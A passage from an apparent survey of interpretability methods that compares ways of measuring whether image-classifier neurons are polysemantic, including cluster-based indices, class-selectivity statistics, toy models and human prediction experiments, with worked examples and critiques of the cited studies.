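| 0.2 | Cats; dogs; cars | Three concepts |
| 0.5 | Cats and dogs; cars | Two concepts, animals and cars |
| 0.8 | All 20 patches | One concept, perhaps "things in a street" |

A common way to avoid choosing the cut by hand is the silhouette score. For each patch, a is the mean distance to the other patches in its cluster and b is the mean distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The patch's score is

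s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and one picks the number of clusters with the highest average. Here, two clusters score 0.75 and three score 0.72, so the answer is two. But if a different model placed cats and dogs 0.4 apart instead of 0.3, two clusters would score 0.70 and three would score 0.78. The answer would then be three, for the same neuron and the same pictures.

The silhouette score can't be used to select a single cluster, because calculating it requires the distance from each point to the nearest other cluster. A method that relies on the score needs another way to recognise a monosemantic neuron.

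### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to solve this by combining three scores. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and ran it on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes. For each neuron in the last two blocks of layers, called layer3 and layer4, they collected the 50 strongest patches, turned them into vectors with CLIP, and split them into between two and five clusters. The three scores are:

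- **S, separation.** The best average silhouette score.
- **Q, agreement with class labels.** How well the clusters line up with the classes of the images that the patches came from, measured by normalised mutual information (0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect match).
- **D, distinctness.** How much better the best text description fits a cluster than the second-best, averaged over clusters. The descriptions came from 1,602 prompts built from class names and generic concepts.

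Any of these scores can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compared each one with 20 scores from a null distribution, computed on data with no real structure. For example, they shuffled the cluster assignments for Q. They converted each difference into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance level, and multiplied the three numbers to get the index. A neuron at chance level on all three has an index of 0.5³ = 0.125.

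Gupta and Kumar say they calibrated S against a null distribution made by rotating all of a neuron's vectors together at random. A rotation preserves the distances between vectors, as they note, and the silhouette score depends only on those distances. The rotated data should therefore score the same as the real data, apart from small differences between clustering runs. Yet they report that S alone perfectly separated real neurons in layer4 from the null. Their code probably did something other than what they describe, so the calibrated S is hard to interpret.

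D measures whether each cluster has a clear best description, but not whether those descriptions differ, so two clusters of dog pictures could both fit "dog" very well and still give a high D. Q doesn't prevent this either, because the class labels can be narrow. A neuron for dogs whose patches split neatly by breed would score well on Q, though most people would call it faceted.

Gupta and Kumar set no level above which a neuron counts as polysemantic, so they report no share for either block. Instead, they report how often a randomly chosen real neuron scores higher on the index than a randomly chosen null one, which is 98.7% of the time in layer4 and 94.0% in layer3. (One sentence in the paper gives 59.9% for layer4, apparently by mistake.) These percentages don't measure how many neurons are polysemantic, because a monosemantic neuron whose patches showed dogs in two poses might also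 score higher than null data.

The median neuron in layer4 scored higher than three quarters of the neurons in layer3, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity emerges with depth. But the high-scoring layer3 neurons mostly responded to textures and simple patterns, while those in layer4 responded to things like dog faces and car wheels. Class names describe objects better than they describe textures, which would raise Q and D in layer4 even if neurons in both blocks were equally polysemantic.

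Most of the high-scoring neurons in layer4 had two or three clusters, and very few had four or five. Since the search started at two clusters, these counts don't show how many neurons have only one.

Gupta and Kumar's own figures show rankings that appear sensitive to the settings, although they call the rankings robust to reasonable changes. The ranking based on 50 patches had a rank correlation of about 0.21 with the ranking based on 10 patches, and only 0.42 with the one based on 40. The top 40 patches are all among the top 50, so dropping a fifth of the patches was enough to reorder the neurons substantially. Changing the text model used for D also changed the scores substantially, and the two sets of scores on 200 neurons had a correlation of about 0.21.

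Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring neurons by pasting patches into images at the spot where the neuron fired most. A patch from the same cluster raised the neuron's activation, while a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. That may be right, but the second result is odd for a polysemantic neuron, which ought to respond to both clusters. Activation may have dropped because the pasted patch didn't fit its new surroundings.

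### What people saw in the patches

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* checks its polysemanticity formula against people's judgements. Because there are always two clusters, the formula reduces to 1 minus the cosine similarity of their summed vectors. The score is 0 if these vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

With the made-up distances above, the neuron for cats, dogs and cars would score 0.65, and a neuron with ten cat patches and ten dog patches would score 0.23. A cut-off of 0.2 would flag both neurons, but a cut-off of 0.5 would flag only the first.

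In the user study, the researchers showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers the 20 image patches that most strongly activated individual neurons in three versions of ResNet. Participants said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or no common theme. The researchers scored "one" as 0 (monosemantic), "two" and "three or more" as 1 (polysemantic), and "no common theme" as 0.5.

Each task also included a control question with patches from either one or two clear neurons. The researchers kept the 85 of 108 results with at least 72% accuracy on these questions. The paper reports correlations above 0.74 between its computed measures and people's judgements.

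Scoring "no common theme" as 0.5 avoids forcing a verdict on a neuron nobody understands. But it makes the average ambiguous. If ten people all see no theme, the neuron scores 0.5, and so does a neuron for which five people see one theme and five see two. The scoring can also decide the result. Suppose that four people see one theme, three see two, and three see none:

| How "no common theme" counts | Average | Polysemantic if the average must exceed 0.5? |
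|---|---|---|
| As 0.5 | 0.45 | No |
| As polysemantic | 0.60 | Yes |
| Left out | 0.43 | No |

The paper also compares networks by their average scores, which it reports as percentages. A ResNet-34 trained on a subset of ImageNet scored 91.5% for polysemanticity, and adding a penalty on large activations during training reduced this to 67.0%. The same penalty hardly changed the score of a VGG-13, which went from 83.3% to 83.2%. The 91.5% means that the two clusters were on average nearly at right angles. None of these scores is a percentage of neurons, and they can't be converted to one without a cut-off.

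### Second meanings at lower activations

Mu and Andreas's inspection and the cluster scores both depend on a neuron's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from those activations. They set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet images. They calculated what share of the total change came from the images that activated the neuron most.

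| Strongest images included | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, layer4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10% | 14% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31% | 39% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77% | 85% |

In layer4, an image among the top 100 has about ten times the effect of an average image, but these images are so few that they account for only 2% of the total effect.

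This alone doesn't show that neurons have more than one meaning, because a bird neuron could respond strongly to clear pictures of birds and weakly to blurry ones. To tell the difference, one has to look at the inputs that activate the neuron weakly. Oikarinen and Weng found that neuron 140 in layer4 responds to different kinds of bird with different strengths, and they call it mostly monosemantic. Neuron 136 responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, so someone who saw only the inputs that activate it most would call it a snow neuron.

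To capture such cases, they describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts:

activation ≈ w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

where P is the probability that the concept is in the image, estimated by a model similar to CLIP. They fit the weights to all the images, not just the strongest. For neuron 136, the largest weights are on snowmobiles, skis and sleds.

In the last layer before the output of ResNet-50, the activations predicted from these sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection's labels. A correlation of 0.38 means the sum accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The rest could come from further concepts, or from things that no list of nouns describes well.

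*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) similarly extends the logical formulas. It divides a neuron's activations into ranges and finds a formula for each. Oikarinen and Weng object that the result is hard to read because it gives each neuron 15 concepts with complicated interactions.

On this account, the 31% that Mu and Andreas found is probably too low. Their masks covered only the top 0.5% of activations, so they could easily have counted a neuron like 136 as meaningful.

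### Facets or unrelated concepts?

An OR in a formula or a second cluster may only reflect different aspects of one broader concept. Several of the examples above are less clearly polysemantic when one looks for something their concepts share.

| Neuron | Concepts found | What they might share | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unit 106 | Several kinds of sports field | Sports fields | Faceted |
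| ResNet-50, neuron 140 | Several kinds of bird | Birds | Faceted |
| ResNet-18, rail detector | Cradles, buses, fire escapes | Vertical rails | One visual concept |
| VGG-13, neuron 0 | Feathers, including flamingo feathers; sunsets | Pink and orange colours | Unclear |
| ResNet-18, "clean room" neuron | Clean rooms, ice, igloos | Bright white surfaces | Unclear |
| ResNet-50, neuron 136 | Snow and skiing; dogs | Sled dogs | Probably polysemantic |
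| ResNet-50, channel 1680 | Column-like shapes; foliage | Nothing obvious | Probably polysemantic |

Neuron 136 is hard to classify because snow and dogs are different concepts but often appear together in pictures of sleds. If the neuron responds to dogs only in snow, it might just detect dog sledding, but a response to a dog on a sofa would rule that out.

The same approach works for the other neurons. Researchers can guess what the concepts share, then find images that have the shared property but none of the listed concepts. For example, if a neuron fires for cradles, buses and fire escapes because it detects vertical rails, it should also fire for the bars of a prison cell. If it didn't fire for other rails, it would be polysemantic.

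Mu and Andreas came closest to this when they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, and the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". This suggests that the neuron's response to igloos affects what the network does, which a formula alone could not have established. The same edit did not fool other networks, so Mu and Andreas consider the effect a quirk of this one. Finding out whether the neuron responds to igloos or to anything large and white would require pasting in something like a white tent.

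## Selectivity statistics for image classifiers

The test images for an image classifier already have class labels, such as "minibus" or "monarch butterfly", so researchers can calculate how strongly a neuron favours one class over the others without asking anyone to describe the neuron. Several statistics measure this, and the same neuron can score high on one and low on another.

### The formulas

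Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience. They averaged a neuron's activation over the test images in each class and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the highest class mean and μ_rest is the mean over all other classes. This mean-activity index is 0 if every class has the same mean and 1 if the neuron is active for only one class. Later studies, including *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) and *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), use the same index.

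The other common statistics need a threshold above which the neuron counts as active:

- precision = (active images from the class) / (all active images)
- recall = (active images from the class) / (all images from the class)
- false-alarm rate = (active images from other classes) / (all images from other classes)
- informedness = recall − false-alarm rate

Maximum informedness is the highest informedness that a neuron reaches for any class at any threshold.

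Researchers have often measured precision only on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. For *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), by several of the people who later built Network Dissection, crowd workers labelled what a neuron's top 60 images had in common. Precision was the percentage of those images that fitted the label, and a neuron counted as an object detector if its label was an object and its precision was above 75%.

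The strictest test is whether a neuron is localist, meaning every image of one class activates it more than any image of any other class does.

(Some papers swap the names "precision" and "recall", because they treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction. The definitions above apply throughout this section.)

### One neuron, 0.90 and 2%

Suppose that a test set has 1,000 classes of 50 images each. A neuron fires at 1 for all 50 images of one class and for 5% of the other 49,950 images, and is otherwise silent. Its mean for the favoured class is 1 and its mean for the rest is 0.05, so

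selectivity = (1 − 0.05) / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.90

The neuron is active on 50 images from its class and about 2,498 others, so

precision = 50 / 2,548 ≈ 2%

The neuron's recall is 100% and its informedness is 0.95. When it fires, the picture belongs to another class 98% of the time, but three of the four statistics make it look like an excellent detector. The index and the informedness stay high because both average the neuron's mistakes over a huge number of images from other classes.

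This matters for counting polysemantic neurons. The next table shows the same calculation for neurons that fire equally for every image in several classes and for no other images.

| The neuron fires for | Mean-activity index | Precision for any one class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 class | 1.000 | 100% |
| 2 unrelated classes | 0.998 | 50% |
| 5 unrelated classes | 0.992 | 20% |
| 51 unrelated classes | 0.905 | 2% |
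| 100 breeds of dog | 0.820 | 1% |

A neuron that responds to two unrelated things, the standard example of polysemanticity, has an almost perfect index, while one that responds to dogs in general, which most people would call monosemantic, has the lowest score in the table. Precision is low for the neuron with two unrelated classes, but it is even lower for the dog neuron.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such measures on neurons from vision and language models. They randomly deleted half of the correct labels for each neuron's concept, which should lower the score if the measure is sound. IoU fell noticeably for 94% of neurons, but the difference between the two means (the numerator of the index) did so for only 60%, and a measure equivalent to informedness for 64%. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that labels go missing this way naturally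 when neurons are polysemantic. If a neuron fires for cats or cars but its label is only "cat", half of the labels are missing.

They also ran the opposite test, adding random labels until the concept was twice as common. Precision on the strongest inputs did not fall for any neuron, because extra labels cannot reduce the share of those inputs labeled with the concept. "Animal" is therefore as good a label for a pet neuron as "pet" by that measure. Most failures in both tests came from rare concepts, and every ImageNet class is rare.

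### Seven measures on AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared these statistics on neurons in AlexNet. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They analysed 233 neurons from conv5, the last convolutional layer, and 2,738 from fc6 and 2,239 from fc7, the next two layers. They approximated a neuron's precision by taking the images that activated it most strongly and finding the largest share that came from one class.

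The results for fc7 depend almost entirely on which statistic is used. Of the 2,239 neurons, 1,487 (66%) had a mean-activity index above 0.9, but only 14 (0.6%) had a precision above 0.9. No neuron in any of the three layers was localist.

The neurons with the highest index usually did not have the highest precision. This table lists the hidden neuron in each layer that scored highest on each measure, with precision calculated on the 100 images that activated the neuron most strongly.

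| Neuron | Chosen for its | Index | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5, 78 | Index | 0.75 | 5% |
| fc6, 582 | Index | 0.93 | 1% |
| fc7, 31 | Index | 0.94 | 11% |
| conv5, 0 | Precision | 0.55 | 77% |
| fc6, 1199 | Precision | 0.92 | 95% |
| fc7, 255 | Precision | 0.90 | 97% |

Across all neurons, the correlation between the two measures was 0.38. Gale and colleagues explain that many neurons output exactly zero for most images, which brings μ_rest close to zero and raises the index. In an extreme case, a neuron that fires for only one image has an index of 1.

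A neuron can also have a high index for more than one class. When Gale and colleagues calculated the index for each neuron's second-best class, the average in fc7 was 0.83, compared with 0.85 for the best class. Neuron 0 in fc7 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activate it most strongly is orangutans, at 14%. Reporting only the top index would make it look like a fairly selective maypole neuron.

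Even the neurons with high precision were poor detectors. Neuron 1199 in fc6 appears to detect monarch butterflies, since 59 of its 60 strongest images show one. But there are 1,241 monarchs among the images, so those 59 give a recall of only 5%, and 72 of the monarchs don't activate the neuron at all. Lowering the activation threshold to the point of maximum informedness (0.82 for this neuron) brings in most of the monarchs, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above this threshold were not monarchs.

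(They call this a false-alarm rate, but by their own formula that rate can't exceed 18% for a neuron with an informedness of 0.82. The figure must be 1 minus precision. Working back from their counts gives a slightly lower value, at most 98.7%, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Gale and colleagues also used an image generator to make 100 pictures that strongly activated each neuron, and asked volunteers whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 4.3% of neurons in conv5 and 3.1% in fc6, compared with 59.3% in the output layer. The conv5 figure is far below the 76% that people could interpret in the Network Dissection study's AlexNet, which was trained on scenes. Much of the gap is probably because Gale and colleagues told their volunteers to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, whereas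 the earlier raters could describe a neuron in those terms. The volunteers also saw generated pictures instead of photographs.

### What became of the bus detectors

Gale and colleagues tested every neuron that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in one layer of each of three networks. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses.

| Network | "Bus" neurons | Highest precision in the 100 strongest images |
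|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on Places365 | 7 | 53% |
| GoogLeNet, trained on Places365 | 17 | 41% |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | 25 | 58% |

None of the 49 neurons reached the 2014 paper's 75% threshold for an object detector, and nine had no bus among the 100 images that activated them most strongly. In VGG-16, the most precise neuron fired to some degree for 99% of the bus images, but also for 49% of the other images. Gale and colleagues conclude that these neurons are somewhat sensitive to buses but should not be called bus detectors.

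That seems right, though the test is a little harsh. Only 0.3% of the images were buses, so a precision of 53% is about 180 times what one would expect by chance. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one label, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" would count as a mistake even if there were a bus in the background. And Network Dissection had tested the neurons on different images, region by region. These points might justify calling the best few neurons bus detectors, but it's hard to see how they could justify it for the nine whose strongest images included no buses.

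### Toy models with known features

In a real classifier, nobody has the full list of things that a neuron might respond to. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, got around this by building small networks whose features they had chosen themselves. In the main task, they compressed 512 features into 64 numbers and trained a network with one layer of neurons to recover the originals. They then switched on each feature alone, at full strength, and computed for each neuron

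r = (response to its strongest feature) / (δ + sum of its responses to all features)

Here δ is 10⁻¹⁰, which prevents division by zero, and negative responses count as zero in the sum. A neuron that responds to exactly one feature has an r of 1 (ignoring δ). One that responds equally to two has an r of 0.5, and one that never fires has an r of 0.

Jermyn and colleagues generally call a neuron monosemantic if r is above 0.999, meaning its responses to the other 511 features add up to less than about a thousandth of its response to the strongest one. They describe this threshold as arbitrary, but in a network with 1,024 neurons they found a distinct group with an r of 1, so at least these neurons would count as monosemantic at any threshold.

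The important difference from the mean-activity index is that r divides by the sum of the other responses instead of their average. If one treats the 1,000 classes in the worked example as features, the neuron that scored 0.90 on the index has

r = 1 / (1 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

which is the same as its precision.

With this measure, Jermyn and colleagues can count monosemantic neurons directly. In one of the 1,024-neuron networks, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two, a total of 513 neurons, or about half. Networks trained with a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) had far fewer monosemantic neurons but did the task equally well. So even with known features and a strict measure, the share of monosemantic neurons varied between networks with the same design and task.

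The 0.999 threshold is unsuitable for AlexNet and ImageNet classes. The toy networks had to recover exactly the features on the list, whereas a hidden layer in a classifier may represent wheels, fur or stripes, each of which appears in many classes. A neuron that detected wheels perfectly would therefore fail the threshold.

### Current measures

More recent work relies less on class labels. In their 2026 study of neuron populations, Dravid and colleagues use one measure for language models and another for vision models.

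For a language model, they compare a neuron's output weights with the vector that the model uses to predict each token v in its vocabulary:

s_v = cos(output weights of the neuron, prediction vector of v)

They then compute the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is 0 for a bell curve and large when a few values lie far from the rest. A high value means the neuron strongly affects the predictions of a small set of tokens.

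Kurtosis has a similar limitation to the mean-activity index. It depends on how large the similarities are but not on which tokens they belong to, so ten tokens about butterflies give the same result as five about butterflies and five about tax. It also measures the neuron's effect on the output, while most definitions of polysemanticity concern the inputs that activate it. Dravid and colleagues report averages and set no cut-off, so their results don't show what share of neurons is monosemantic.

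Vision models have no vocabulary to compare neurons with, so Dravid and colleagues use GPT-5.4 as a judge. They pass 50,000 generated images through the vision model and average each neuron's activation over each image. For each neuron, they give GPT-5.4 the 20 images with the highest averages, with maps of where the neuron fired, and ask whether a single visual feature explains all 20.

They checked the judge, GPT-5.4, on 500 neurons from OpenCLIP, a CLIP-style model. After seeing a neuron's top 20 images, GPT-5.4 had to pick the next five strongest from a set that also contained five images from the bottom half of the ranking. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its precision was 87% and its recall was 70%.

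This is decent evidence that the judge detects real patterns in the strongest inputs. But half of the test images were positives, so the test hides the problem shown in the worked example. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 wrongly picked about 11% of the weak images. If only 1% of a larger collection strongly activated the neuron, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6%. The test also left out images with middling activations, where a second meaning could easily be missed.

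### Is the localist test too strict?

Some networks do have neurons that pass the localist test. Gale and colleagues cite earlier work by Bowers and others, who found localist neurons in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. These neurons appeared when the networks had to remember several words at once, but not when they learned words one by one. The test needs no rater or threshold, and it covers all of a neuron's activations. If a neuron passes, its activation alone shows whether a picture belongs to the class, which is what people tend to assume "butterfly detector" means.

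The main weakness of these statistics is that they test for classes, and a neuron may detect a feature that isn't a class. Gale and colleagues accept that neuron 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. If that feature were, say, an orange and black pattern, the neuron could be perfectly monosemantic and still miss a monarch with folded wings. Bau and colleagues found their airplane neuron in a network trained on scene classes such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", none of which is simply "airplane". The neuron would fail a localist test on those classes even if it detected airplanes flawlessly. Morcos and colleagues say they measured selectivity for classes and not for features in general.

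The test is also fragile, because one mislabelled photograph among 721,536 could make a neuron fail. It can be too lenient as well, because it doesn't measure the size of the gap between the classes. If the neuron in the worked example fired at 1.01 for its own class instead of 1, it would count as localist despite firing almost as strongly for about 2,500 other images.

The choice of images matters too. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) discusses a neuron in a human patient that responded selectively to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. The researchers had shown the patient only about 100 images, and a later estimate was that 50 to 150 others would also have activated the neuron. The paper proposes testing a neuron on all the data one could reasonably expect the network to tell apart, and it uses a task simple enough to try every possible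 input, which is impossible with photographs.

Another approach tests whether selective neurons matter to the network. Morcos and colleagues switched neurons off one at a time and found that the index poorly predicted the damage. In a network trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, more selective neurons were less important (a rank correlation of −0.43). *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that this holds for overall accuracy, but that selectivity predicts the damage to specific classes reasonably well. A neuron can therefore help the network recognise a class without being close to localist.

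Passing the localist test on a broad set of images would be good evidence that a neuron is monosemantic, but failing it is only weak evidence that the neuron is polysemantic. So even though the three AlexNet layers had no localist neurons, some of their neurons could still be monosemantic.

Gale and colleagues mention a more moderate standard, which requires a detector to have more hits than misses (recall above 50%) and more hits than false alarms (precision above 50%) at some threshold. They don't report how many neurons meet it. The most precise bus neuron probably doesn't, because its 100 strongest images include 58 buses, only 19% of the 300 in the test. Catching half of the buses would require a lower threshold, and precision would probably drop below 50%.

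## Tests of whether people can predict a vision neuron's response

A neuron may respond to something that has no class label and no obvious name. Researchers can still test whether people can predict its response by showing them images that activate it, then asking which of two new images will activate it more. People don't have to name the concept, so a neuron that responds to the corner of a room can score as well as one that responds to dogs.

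### The two-choice test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on neurons in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) for *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They wanted to know whether images generated by feature visualisation help people understand a neuron, and used ordinary photographs as a baseline.

1. They ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and averaged each neuron's activation over the whole image.
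2. For each neuron, a participant saw nine images that activated it very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. These reference images were either all photographs or all generated.
3. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's range, and picked the one that they thought activated it more.
4. The participant then learned which answer was right.

The new photographs were extreme too. The strong one ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000, and the weak one was among the bottom 20. Borowski and colleagues chose such clear cases to estimate the best performance that people could achieve.

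Guessing gives 50%, so the scores look higher than they are. If a participant knows the answer on a share k of trials and guesses on the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2

and k = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 80% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer 60% of the time. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation in a similar way, as people's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

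A participant can also answer correctly by recognising the weak photograph, and some told Borowski and colleagues that the weak reference images were crucial for this. But the researchers measured activations before the nonlinear function, which in this network turns negative numbers into zero. The difference between a very negative activation and a slightly negative one is therefore mostly lost before the next layer, so part of what people learned in this test may have had little to do with what the neuron passes to the rest of the network.

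### Accuracy with photographs and generated images

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 neurons. Borowski and colleagues had picked 36 at random and nine that looked easy to interpret, but the hand-picked neurons were at most slightly easier than the random ones. In the second experiment, 23 participants, 13 of them without any expertise, judged 80 randomly chosen neurons. Experts did no better than lay people.

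Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test on nine networks, with over 1,900 crowd workers and about 30 answers per neuron.

| Experiment | Neurons | Reference images | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first | 45 | 9 strong, 9 weak | 92% | 82% |
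| Borowski and colleagues, second | 80 | 9 strong, 9 weak | 91% | 72% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second | 80 | 1 strong | 73% | About 65% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 767 | 9 strong, 9 weak | About 80% | Lower |

When Borowski and colleagues showed no reference images, participants were close to chance. The photographs in their first experiment therefore improved accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points, and the generated images by roughly 30.

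The generated images did worse, which is a little surprising because researchers make them specifically to show what a neuron responds to. One possible reason is that they activate the neuron about ten times as strongly as any photograph does, so they may show behaviour that rarely matters for photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested networks ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs (ConvNeXt and the vision transformer) were somewhat harder. This is evidence against the hope that bigger networks would have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

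The average of 80% is consistent with many different shares of interpretable neurons. Every neuron could score 80%, or 60% of them could score 100% while people guessed on the other 40%. Zimmermann and colleagues found large differences between neurons, but they collected 30 answers for each, so the measured score of a neuron whose true accuracy is 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. They also chose a layer at random before choosing a neuron within it, so a narrow layer counted as much as a wide one. The average over all the neurons in a network could differ from 80%.

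### Why a neuron with two meanings can score well

Participants can correctly predict a neuron's response even when the neuron is polysemantic. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, so its nine strongest images might show five cats and four cars. If one of the new photographs is a car and the other is a beach, almost anyone would correctly pick the car.

In fact, two meanings should hardly lower the score. Suppose that a neuron responds equally often to k unrelated concepts and that each strong image shows one of them at random. The participant recognises the right photograph if its concept appears among the n strong reference images, and otherwise guesses. Then

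expected accuracy = 1 − ½ × (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

| Unrelated concepts | Chance that the concept is missing from nine references | Expected accuracy, nine references | Expected accuracy, one reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 99.9% | 75% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 99% | 67% |
| 5 | 13% | 93% | 60% |
| 10 | 39% | 81% | 55% |
| 20 | 63% | 68% | 53% |

Under these assumptions, a neuron with five unrelated meanings would score about as well as the average neuron in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, and one with ten would match the average in the nine networks. Real participants also make mistakes on neurons with one meaning, so these scores don't show that typical neurons have five or ten. But a high score puts no useful upper limit on how many neurons are polysemantic.

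A single reference image would better separate monosemantic from polysemantic neurons, at least in this idealised model. People did much worse with one strong photograph than with nine strong and nine weak ones, as the model predicts for polysemantic neurons. But one photograph is also a poor clue to a monosemantic neuron. If it shows a dog on grass next to a fence, the participant has to guess whether the neuron responds to the dog, the grass or the fence.

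A low score is weak evidence too. Borowski and colleagues looked at the neurons that people found difficult and suggested several causes:

- The reference images were diverse.
- The images had something in common that didn't match any ordinary human concept.
- The deciding feature was very small, such as an eye.
- One of the new photographs had something in common with both the strong and the weak references.

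Only diverse images point towards several meanings, and even they could share something that nobody noticed. For one neuron in the last layer tested, only four of ten participants chose correctly when they saw photographs, but nine of ten did when they saw generated images. The neuron was the same in both conditions, so the low score with photographs can't be entirely due to how many things it responds to. (With ten answers per condition, some of the difference could also be luck.)

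Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants answered correctly without knowing how. Participants mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects. A correct choice may therefore come from a vague visual resemblance rather than a concept the participant could state.

### What happens with less extreme images

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two versions of ResNet-50 with harder pairs. They kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the neuron's activations instead of from the most extreme activations.

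People's accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where it was close to chance with generated reference images. The neurons that were easiest to predict with extreme images weren't reliably the easiest with less extreme ones, so testing with extreme images doesn't give a stable ranking of neurons.

This could be because some neurons respond more weakly to a second subject. For the ResNet-50 neuron that responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs, the reference images would all be snow scenes, so they would not help people if the less extreme photograph showed a dog.

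A monosemantic neuron could also fail the hard test if its concept is rare. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so each class makes up about 0.1% of the images. If a neuron responded only to monarch butterflies, the butterfly images would occupy about the top 0.1% of its activations, well above the 99th percentile. The photographs in the harder pairs would then contain no butterflies, and people would be guessing about small differences in the neuron's background activity.

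Zimmermann and colleagues considered a version of this objection and checked the distribution of activations. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate bump for the strongest images, and took this to mean that the strongest and the somewhat weaker images belong to the same kind of behaviour. This partly answers the objection, but I would not expect 0.1% of the images to form a visible bump if their activations varied a lot. The fall in accuracy shows that people understand only the extremes, but it's less clear how much of this limit is due to second meanings.

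### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons with human participants would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that its developers had tuned to match human judgements of how similar two images look.

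Their method compares each of the two new photographs with the reference images. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph q and a set of references E. With a plus for strong and a minus for weak,

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

D is large if the strong photograph resembles the strong references and the weak photograph resembles the weak ones. A standard S-shaped function turns D into a probability of choosing correctly:

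p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αD))

The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs. The researchers set α using 5% of the neurons that people had already rated.

(They give α as 0.16. But each similarity lies between −1 and 1, so D can't exceed 4 and p couldn't exceed 0.65 with that value. They report scores of 0.99, so they probably divided D by 0.16 instead of multiplying.)

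The score's averages for the 14 experimental conditions of the 2023 study had a correlation of 0.98 with human accuracy. For individual neurons the correlation was 0.80, and the researchers estimate that noise in the human answers would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82.

They also checked the machine scores of neurons that nobody had rated. From GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 such neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each network, then tested 236 people on them. The top group had an average machine score of 0.99 in both networks, while the bottom group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Human accuracy was close to these values, with a correlation of 0.85 across neurons.

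People predicted even the 42 worst neurons in GoogLeNet, less than 1% of the network, better than chance on average. If "interpretable" meant predictable better than chance, nearly the whole network would qualify. The share would be lower with a cut-off of 0.9, and nothing about the test favours either cut-off.

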